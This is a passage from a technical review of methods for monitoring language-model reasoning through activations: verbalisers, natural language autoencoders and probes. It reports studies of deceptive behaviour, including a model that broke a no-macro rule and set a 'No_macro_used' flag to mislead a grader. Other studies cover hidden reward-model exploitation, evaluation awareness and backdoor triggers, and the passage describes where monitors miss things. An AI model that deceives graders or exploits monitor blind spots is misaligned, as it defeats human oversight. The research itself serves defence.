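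Cui and colleagues also argue that strong supervision leaves less room for a state to hold several possible solutions. They sampled 100 answers per problem and counted the distinct ones. With GPT-2, an improved Coconut averaged 15.8 distinct answers and CoLaR only 3.2. But SIM-CoT averaged 13.6, slightly more than the weakly supervised CODI at 13.0, and with Llama, CoLaR also gave more than CODI. The evidence for a general effect is weak. Greedy decoding will give a monitor only one step per state, even if the state leaves several open.

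The latent state may also not contain everything the answer depends on. At every position, each layer stores keys, which determine how much later positions attend to it, and values, which are the content they receive. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested which of these carries a calculation from the latent phase to the answer. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 in total. They copied in parts of the model's memory from a run in which 11 red balls remain, and checked whether the answer changed to 19.

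In a GPT-2 reproduction of SIM-CoT, copying the stored values from two middle-to-late layers made the new answer the most probable of four candidates in 96% to 99% of cases. Copying only the current hidden state had a much weaker effect. The decoder reads last-layer states, which affect those stored values at the next position, but the values also depend on the question and earlier positions. Decoded text could therefore omit some of the information the answer depends on.

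The pattern changed again in latent reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic and lookup tasks, copying what the model had stored for the prompt almost always produced the new answer, but copying what it had stored at its latent positions never did. Ding and colleagues caution that the tasks are artificial and that results varied even between training runs of the same method. In such models, a decoder might write a correct solution from latent states that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

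## Decoders trained afterwards to describe activations

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that describes the activations of another model, the *target*, or answers questions about them. Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, it can be used on a model that has already been trained, and the target's weights stay fixed. Most of the research uses ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to latent reasoning models of around one billion.

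### Patching an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then runs a second prompt, usually on another copy of the same model, and replaces one of its activations with the saved one. The second prompt might be a question, such as "What is the name of the city?", or an unfinished sentence. The method's output is the text the model writes after this prompt.

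It isn't obvious which layer should receive the saved activation. The usual Patchscopes evaluation tries every layer and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each question gets 32 attempts. Someone monitoring the model without knowing the answer couldn't tell which of the 32 outputs to trust.

Decoders trained to describe activations do much better than untrained methods. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods could answer questions about the text Llama-3.1-8B had just processed, given a single activation from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained methods Patchscopes and SelfIE scored 0.03 and 0.12, while three trained verbalisers scored between 0.42 and 0.49.

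### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA, one of those three, trains the verbaliser on triples of activations, a question and an answer. To make a triple, researchers instruct the target to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then write a question whose answer follows from the instruction. For "What is the assistant's tone?", the answer might be "Formal and professional". The verbaliser receives the activations $h$ and the question $q$ but not the conversation, and learns to write the answer $a$:

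$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(a_t \mid h, q, a_{<t})$$

Only the verbaliser's weights, $\phi$, change.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples, in the hope of getting a verbaliser that could answer any question. An activation oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

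$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length. Multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes the added vector as long as the existing one, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The training data combines LatentQA's conversations, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and examples in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Researchers can make these prediction examples from any text, without writing questions.

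Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that the target's input didn't contain. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed secret encoded instructions, and the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's text outperformed the oracle.

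An oracle's answer is hard to trust on its own. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence. The question can also suggest an answer. If a monitor asks whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

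A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models at Anthropic, a verbaliser and a *reconstructor*, in the following loop:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with one activation $h$ in place of a token's embedding. It writes a description $d$ of up to about 500 tokens.
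2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat h$.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer where the researchers collected $h$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the activation the reconstructor computes from a description differs from the activation being described, so a learned linear map has to convert the first into the second.

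The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from $\bar h$ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

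The verbaliser can score well without writing readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, it wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the loop raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training also penalises the verbaliser for drifting from its original style.

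The loop needs no labels, so it might suit latent states, which have no written text at their positions to ask questions about. But the initial summaries depend on text, and a verbaliser that has learned to summarise the preceding text could describe the question instead of the reasoning.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

Suppose the target model reads something about the United States, and a verbaliser, asked about the currency, writes "dollar". The target's activation may represent the dollar, or it may represent only "United States", with the verbaliser supplying the currency from its own training. In the second case, the verbaliser's answer gives the monitor no information about the target that it couldn't have got from the prompt.

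Li and colleagues tested this on factual questions in six categories that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalisers. They compared two verbalisers with the same base model given the input text and no activations. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-style tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

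A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the verbalisers revealed anything beyond the input, though they may still have used the activations.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a verbaliser to work this way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, applied it to the factual questions, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstruction used activations from every input token, the Llama model's accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as the LatentQA-style verbaliser's. A verbaliser could therefore get its whole score by recovering the prompt and answering from memory, a shortcut known as *text inversion*.

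Researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people to separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's. In the first version, people's attributes fitted their names, so their countries were easy to guess. The LatentQA-style verbaliser got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, it got nothing right in any category.

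In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned the invented biographies and the target hadn't. A faithful verbaliser should have found nothing, but it gave the "correct" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Some of these matches may be luck, because the verbaliser's training data had at most ten values per attribute.

The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the zero scores. In a later experiment with invented biographies, a probe trained directly on the target model's activations scored only 18% to 38%. A fact about a person can be stored in a model without being easy to extract from its activations when it processes the person's name.

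### Controls for the input and the verbaliser

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles. The target model's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply an attribute such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an oracle reached 35%. These scores are low for a monitor, but text inversion can't explain the improvement because the attributes weren't in the text.

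A cleaner control keeps the text and the verbaliser the same and changes only the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies an autoencoder's verbaliser to three fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a different secret word. All three processed the same message, but the verbaliser gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations. This test requires the verbaliser to still work on a fine-tuned target, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in FVE when the fine-tuning is light.

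Descriptions can also be more useful than the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a task of identifying an essay writer's native language from their English. The model Qwen3-8B was given either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it, and did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The verbalisers in the first test by Li and colleagues had shown no such advantage. However, the verbaliser could have inferred the native language from clues in the activations that the target never combined.

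Using a different model as the verbaliser would make it easier to rule out shared knowledge, but the results are mixed. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 in the six categories. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results with an adapter, a small network that translates the target's activations into inputs for the verbaliser. With this adapter, one shared verbaliser could read several model families, and a larger verbaliser did better than a smaller one, unlike the larger decoders in SIM-CoT. A verbaliser built from the target itself still usually did best.

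Zhao and colleagues make text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the text from the activation without seeing any question. A second model sees only the reconstruction and answers questions about it. If an answer is wrong, a person can read the reconstruction to find out which model made the error. To train the first model, they generated several reconstructions with it and trained it to favour those that preserved more of the original's meaning, names and numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score rose to 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best question-answering verbaliser.

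On summaries of patient notes, the question-answering verbalisers produced a false patient name 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for the two-step method. The two-step method gave the right name only 3% of the time, but a missing name is less likely to mislead a monitor than a false one. The method is "faithful" only in a limited sense, because Zhao and colleagues scored it against the target's input text, which a monitor usually has already. A perfect score would show that the activation preserves the input, but not what the target inferred from it.

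### What a reconstruction score proves

A high FVE proves that the description carries a lot of information about the activation in a form the reconstructor can use, but it doesn't prove that the description is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar system, which the researcher Chalnev developed independently, to make the point that a text can identify an activation without describing it well. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A serial number could do the same without describing the activation, and Chalnev took the result mainly as a sign that the loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

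The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Individual statements are still often false. One description of a passage about Korean history claimed that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a historical chronicle. The topic was right, but that title didn't appear. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training even as FVE rose, so a higher FVE doesn't mean a more truthful description. Deleting a true statement usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general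 themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several token positions.

The score can also fail to reveal omissions, because it gives more weight to information that moves the activation more, regardless of how much that information matters. If the target's reliance on a hint accounts for 0.1% of the variance, a description that leaves it out can still score 0.999. In the Jacobian lens experiments on Claude models, the word-like directions that multi-step reasoning depended on made up less than 10% of the variance, so an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.8 could have missed all of them.

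Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether the target uses what the description mentions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme and that the description reflected that plan.

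### Use in audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. On one prompt, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint of Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

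In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced an example closer to what a monitor would look for. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its output didn't explain why, but the decoder's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

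Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. They decoded the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into text and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Nobody can check these results against what the model believed, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of responses flagged, and pushing the activations towards or away from test awareness changed that share in the expected direction.

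In a test where the model is tempted to blackmail an engineer, the model's text expressed suspicion more often than the decoder's descriptions of its activations did. This is partly because the descriptions covered a sample of only 50 tokens from a long response. But sampling doesn't explain why even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion failed to mention it.

A final experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with access to an autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have learned about the flaws from the same training. This hardly matters to an auditor investigating what the model has learned,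 but it matters much more to someone monitoring whether the model used that knowledge in a particular answer.

### Arithmetic in a single forward pass

To monitor latent reasoning, one may need to follow its individual steps as well as its theme. In 2026, researchers tested whether autoencoders can recover these steps when an ordinary model solves a maths problem without writing out its working. They used about 900 easy competition problems and public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and five repetitions of the problem, and the model had to answer immediately. The verbaliser described the activation at the last position before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the description.

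On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each got 45 right and 78 wrong. Qwen's descriptions were much worse than theirs. The shares of descriptions that met each standard were:

| The description ... | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| at least hints at steps towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
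| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions mixed relevant numbers with irrelevant ones, and a reader who didn't know the answer would have struggled to tell which were which. The researchers concluded that the autoencoders can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal this kind of reasoning.

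The descriptions were least informative when the model was wrong, which is when they would be most useful for monitoring. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers in the full set, only two came with a description that gave a convincing reason for the mistake. In one, Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers edited the description and steered the model with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer. But across 65 such attempts, steering with the right vector fixed the answer 11 times and steering with a vector from an unrelated problem fixed it 10 times, so disturbing the activation in any way may be enough to change an uncertain answer.

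Even the good descriptions might not record the model's reasoning, because a verbaliser that can work out the problem and guess the answer can fill in plausible steps between them. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten did about as well.

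An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B could reliably write a convincing solution that reached the right answer when it received the activations from the problem text. It seemed to do this just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problem on its own rather than describing Qwen's reasoning.

Some of the failures may come from the target models. They may have guessed many answers without any intermediate steps, and a model's answer may not yet be determined two-thirds of the way through its layers, where these autoencoders read it. But the autoencoders are also too imprecise. In one problem, the model has to calculate how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, and the researchers varied the price. For all three models, the average activation across the different prices was closer to each individual activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction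 was. Gemma's autoencoder still captured some of the change in price, while Qwen's captured almost none.

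## Residual activations and the probes that read them

An autoencoder can lose small differences when it turns an activation into words, as happened in the test with soup prices. A probe scores the activation directly.

### Which activations to record

Every activation belongs to a layer and a token position, and researchers have to choose both. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so a run of 200 tokens produces 3,200 vectors. Ferreira and colleagues keep the vectors from only six layers to save storage.

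No single layer is best for every property. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to detect hint-driven answers in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and detection improved with layer depth in all three. But in one of them, Qwen-3-8B, probes worked best on a middle layer for identifying which option the hint had named. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing one layer by training a small probe on each of several layers and learning how to weight them. This did at least as well as using a single layer.

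Whether one records the vector before or after normalisation also matters. Each component of a layer works on a rescaled copy of the running sum. Rescaling removes the vector's length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical. Ferreira and colleagues save the sum before rescaling, which lets a probe use the length as well as the direction.

An activation's position determines what it can contain. At the end of the prompt, it can reflect only what the model has computed from the question and the hint, but a monitor that detects something there can act before the model answers. Activations at latent or written steps can also reflect the reasoning so far, and those at the answer can reflect the prompt and all the reasoning.

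### Why the answer token is informative

Suppose a model answers 18 to the duck-egg problem. The embedding of "18" is the same whether the model calculated the number or copied it from the user's hint. But attention then adds information from earlier positions, including the hint and any latent states. The activation at "18" can therefore reflect that the number matches the hint, or that the latent states indicated a different number.

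The colon just before the answer is also a promising position because the model has to produce "18" from the activation there. In CODI, this is the token where training aligns the student's activations with the teacher's.

The origin of the answer may still not be readable at either position. Ferreira and colleagues let the probe learn which of the answer's tokens to use, and found that its decisions tended to depend on the number or option itself.

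### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each entry of an activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

A fine-tuned text monitor ends in the same formula, but training a linear probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation extends along it. A linear probe can therefore detect a property only if that property already varies along a single direction in the model's activations.

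Mirtaheri and Belkin use a non-linear probe, the Recursive Feature Machine. It scores an activation by its similarity to labelled examples and repeatedly relearns which directions should count towards similarity. It beat a linear probe in most of their comparisons, though not for Llama-3.1-8B at the end of its written reasoning. A more flexible probe finds more, but with such a probe it is less clear whether the model had computed the property or the probe computed it from other information.

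### The attention probe

A linear probe takes one vector, while an answer or a chain of thought has many. The attention probe of Ferreira and colleagues learns which tokens to rely on. For each token $i$ in layer $\ell$, it computes two numbers from the activation $a_i^\ell$:

$$q_i = \theta_q^\top a_i^\ell, \qquad v_i = \theta_v^\top a_i^\ell$$

The query score $q_i$ determines how much the token counts, and the value score $v_i$ determines whether it raises or lowers the result. A softmax over the query scores turns them into weights that add up to 1, and the layer's score is the weighted sum of the values:

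$$w_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}, \qquad g_\ell = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

An invented example has three tokens:

| Token | Query score | $e^{q}$ | Weight | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 2 |

The weighted sum is 1.70, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.85. A plain average of the values would be 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, because the two less relevant tokens would count as much as the third. If the third token's value were −2, its high weight would pull the probability down to 0.16.

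The example uses only one layer. With several, the probe learns a weight $c_\ell$ for each layer's score, an idea that Ferreira and colleagues took from Chrabąszcz and colleagues:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell c_\ell\, g_\ell + b\Big)$$

In a model with 2,048-entry vectors, $\theta_q$ and $\theta_v$ together have 4,096 parameters per layer, or 24,576 across six layers. The six layer weights and the constant $b$ bring the total to 24,583. This is tiny next to a billion-parameter model but large compared with the training data. For arithmetic, Ferreira and colleagues had 1,500 problems and set aside a fifth to choose the best version of the probe, which left 1,200 for training. With about 20 parameters per training example, a probe can easily memorise its training set, so only its score on new problems means much.

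### Hints that the chain leaves out

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether activations show the influence of a hint that the written reasoning doesn't mention. Their hints were an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, and an XML tag naming the correct option. They ran each question with and without a hint and sorted the responses into three groups. *Motivated* responses switch to the hinted option, *resistant* ones keep the original answer, and *aligned* ones give the hinted option with or without the hint. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded any chain of thought that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

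Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer. The baseline was GPT-5-nano, given the prompt, chain and answer, and an explanation of how the hint worked. A probe applied before the model started writing did about as well as this baseline. A probe applied at the end of the chain did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama. When the early probe also had to rule out resistant cases, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

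The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled responses to up to 3,200 questions per dataset, while GPT-5-nano is a small model and had no labelled examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in training rather than from information missing from the text.

### Predicting harmful answers

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave the text monitors a better chance of succeeding. They sent harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and predicted from each chain of thought whether the model would refuse. The chains often mix warnings with plans to help, and in one case the model wrote that a request was illegal and then answered it.

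The linear probe used the last-layer activation at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. In one test, it did better than GPT-4.1 even though both received the same 100 labelled examples. It also did better than seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the chain of thought.

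Chan and colleagues mainly report F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the predicted refusals were real, and how many of the real refusals the monitor predicted. F1 depends on the monitor's threshold. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds, and on this measure the probe's lead disappears for two of the three models below. The results are for one set of harmful requests, StrongReject, with the best text monitor chosen separately for each measure:

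| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text monitor, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

For R1-Llama-8B, the winning text monitor was an off-the-shelf classifier for harmful content. For these two models, the chain of thought may contain about as much usable information as the activations, and the text monitors may score lower on F1 because of where their thresholds are set.

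The probe could also predict refusals before the reasoning ended. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the chain began to between 75 and 80 at its end. Surprisingly, probes trained on complete chains did better on partial ones than probes trained to predict ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's response may be largely fixed early. But the score of about 50 before any reasoning shows that the prompt already contains a good deal of information about whether the model will refuse. Some requests are more likely to be refused, and a probe can learn to recognise them.

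### A hidden trigger in a latent reasoning model

All of these models write out their reasoning, but *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested probes on a latent reasoning model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained with Coconut's curriculum. Given a short social scenario, such as one in which Mia's friends make fun of her sister, the model had to output what the character does.

Ramjee built two triggers into the model, an arming trigger and a release trigger. Training examples with only the arming trigger had immoral reasoning but a moral action. When both triggers were present, the action was also immoral. For example, Mia normally tells her friends to stop, but with both triggers she joins in. In tests, the model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with only the arming trigger, 93.8% with only the release trigger and 12.4% with both.

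A monitor that reads only the answer can hardly tell an armed model from an ordinary one. Ramjee trained a linear probe on each latent state to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The test was whether the same probe could separate prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither:

| Latent state | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 89.4% | 0.951 |
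| $z_2$ | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| $z_3$ | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| $z_4$ | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| $z_5$ | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| $z_6$ | 58.3% | 0.651 |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral in its early latent states and then suppresses it, so monitors should focus on those states.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the arming trigger, which appears in every positive prompt and no negative prompt, in both training and testing. Ramjee's design only ensures that the probe can't succeed by detecting the release trigger. Detecting the arming trigger would also explain the decline, since information about one token in the prompt might well fade over six steps. To tell the explanations apart, one could train the model with a third trigger that has no effect on its reasoning and see whether the probe flags that too.

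The latent steps seem to affect the behaviour. When both triggers were present, the model gave moral answers 43.7% of the time with two latent steps and 12.4% with six. This shows that the model uses its latent steps to produce the immoral answer, but it doesn't show that the probe detects that process.

In earlier work on models with hidden triggers, Anthropic found that a linear probe could predict, across many middle layers, whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. Its researchers suspected that inserting the trigger had helped make the signal so clear. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a signal, and the same doubt applies to Ramjee's model.

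### Signals spread over time

Readings from a single token can be erratic. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a probe at every token of the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the final response would be harmful. They tested seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. With single-token readings, the estimated probability of a harmful response changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

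Pooling makes the readings steadier. The probe converts each activation into a shorter vector $u_i$ and keeps the highest value so far in each entry:

$$m_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} u_i$$

A classifier then scores $m_t$. Across the seven models and four kinds of training data, AUROC averaged 0.93 with this method, 0.91 with simple averaging and 0.72 with the last token alone. The last token does better when the training data matches the test data. For probes trained on the models' own responses, AUROC averaged 0.86 with the last token and 0.96 with the pooled version. Language models that read the chains scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

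The probes did worse on harmful responses that follow a harmless-looking chain of thought, where a monitor most needs something other than text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40% of these responses.

How the probability changes over the chain can also be informative. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised it with features such as its final value, its trend and how often it crosses its own average, and trained a second classifier on these. Where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.22 on average. The most useful features described where the probability settled for harmful responses, and how much it fluctuated for wrong answers to maths problems. On maths, the first 5% of the chain was nearly as informative as the whole, but the method often didn't transfer between datasets. For the five Qwen and Llama models, it gave no gain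 when transferred in either direction.

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, use changes over time without training a probe at all. They divide a chain into segments of 500 tokens and average each layer's activations within a segment, which gives a path of $N$ points, $p_1, \ldots, p_N$. With $u = p_N - p_1$ for the overall movement and $d_n = p_n - p_{n-1}$ for each step, they calculate

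$$\text{net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \|d_n\|, \qquad \text{aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \cos(d_n, u)$$

and average each measure over the layers. On the path (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4), the ends are 5 apart, so the net change is 5/3, or about 1.67. The cumulative change is 3 + 4 = 7, and the aligned change is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.7. A straight path between the same ends would have a cumulative change of 5 and an aligned change of 1.

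In three models of about 14 billion parameters, chains that led to correct answers tended to move further overall, more directly and with less wandering. The three measures predicted correct answers on science, maths and route-planning problems with average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the best measure based on the model's confidence in its answer. Chain length could explain part of this difference, and a monitor could get the length from the text. Cumulative change adds up over segments and net change is divided by their number, so both tend to count against long chains. Aligned change depends less directly on length.

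Latent reasoning models with six states have much shorter paths, and no comparable result shows whether the shape of such a path predicts anything.

### Correlates and control tasks

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the property its designers intended. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, an aligned response matches the answer the model gives unaided, which is often correct, while a motivated response replaces that answer with another option, which is often wrong. A probe that detected only whether the model chose a wrong answer would therefore do fairly well. With the correct hints that Ferreira and colleagues use, a probe could instead learn question difficulty, as a fine-tuned text monitor can.

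Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on texts from existing datasets, labelled as harmful or not, rather than on the models' own responses. These probes predicted harmful responses almost as well as probes trained on the responses themselves. The researchers conclude that the probes have learned the concept of harmfulness. Such training data is easy to obtain, but a probe that recognises harmful material may be detecting a dangerous request rather than the model's intention to comply.

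A *control task* tests how much of a probe's score comes from its own ability to learn arbitrary patterns. Researchers keep the activations and the probe but replace the labels with meaningless ones that follow a fixed rule. For hint-reliance, they could toss a coin for each hinted number, which might make every case with the hint 18 positive and every case with the hint 20 negative. They then test the probe on new questions with the same numbers. If it gets 90% right on the real labels and 85% on the meaningless ones, the 90% is poor evidence that the model represents hint-reliance in any special way. The 90% is more convincing if the probe gets only 52% on the meaningless labels.

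A low score on the control task doesn't rule out a correlate like question difficulty, because difficulty is a real pattern rather than an arbitrary one. To rule one out, researchers need positive and negative cases that match on the suspected correlate. For example, they could compare hint-reliant answers only with other answers to questions that the model gets right equally often without a hint. If the score then falls to 0.5, the probe was probably detecting difficulty.

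Like a fine-tuned text monitor, a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas an activation verbaliser can at least take a new question. Even then, a low score may only mean that the data has changed. One harmfulness probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.86 on one test set and 0.31 on another, so on the second it tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. A new classifier trained on how the same probe's readings changed over time reached 0.93, so the readings still contained the information.

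### Testing whether the model uses a feature

Even a probe that finds the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the end of the chain with over 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy was high even when the model had ignored the hint. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell in the middle to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be right, but the hint also stays in the prompt, and attention can copy it into the activations without affecting the answer.

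A causal test changes the activation and checks the answer. With a linear probe, researchers can remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. If $\hat w$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat w = (1, 0)$, this leaves $(0, 4)$. If the direction matters for hint-reliance, the model should now follow hints less often and otherwise perform as before. Removing a random direction instead provides a baseline, since any disturbance can change an uncertain answer. A null result is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information along other directions or at other positions.

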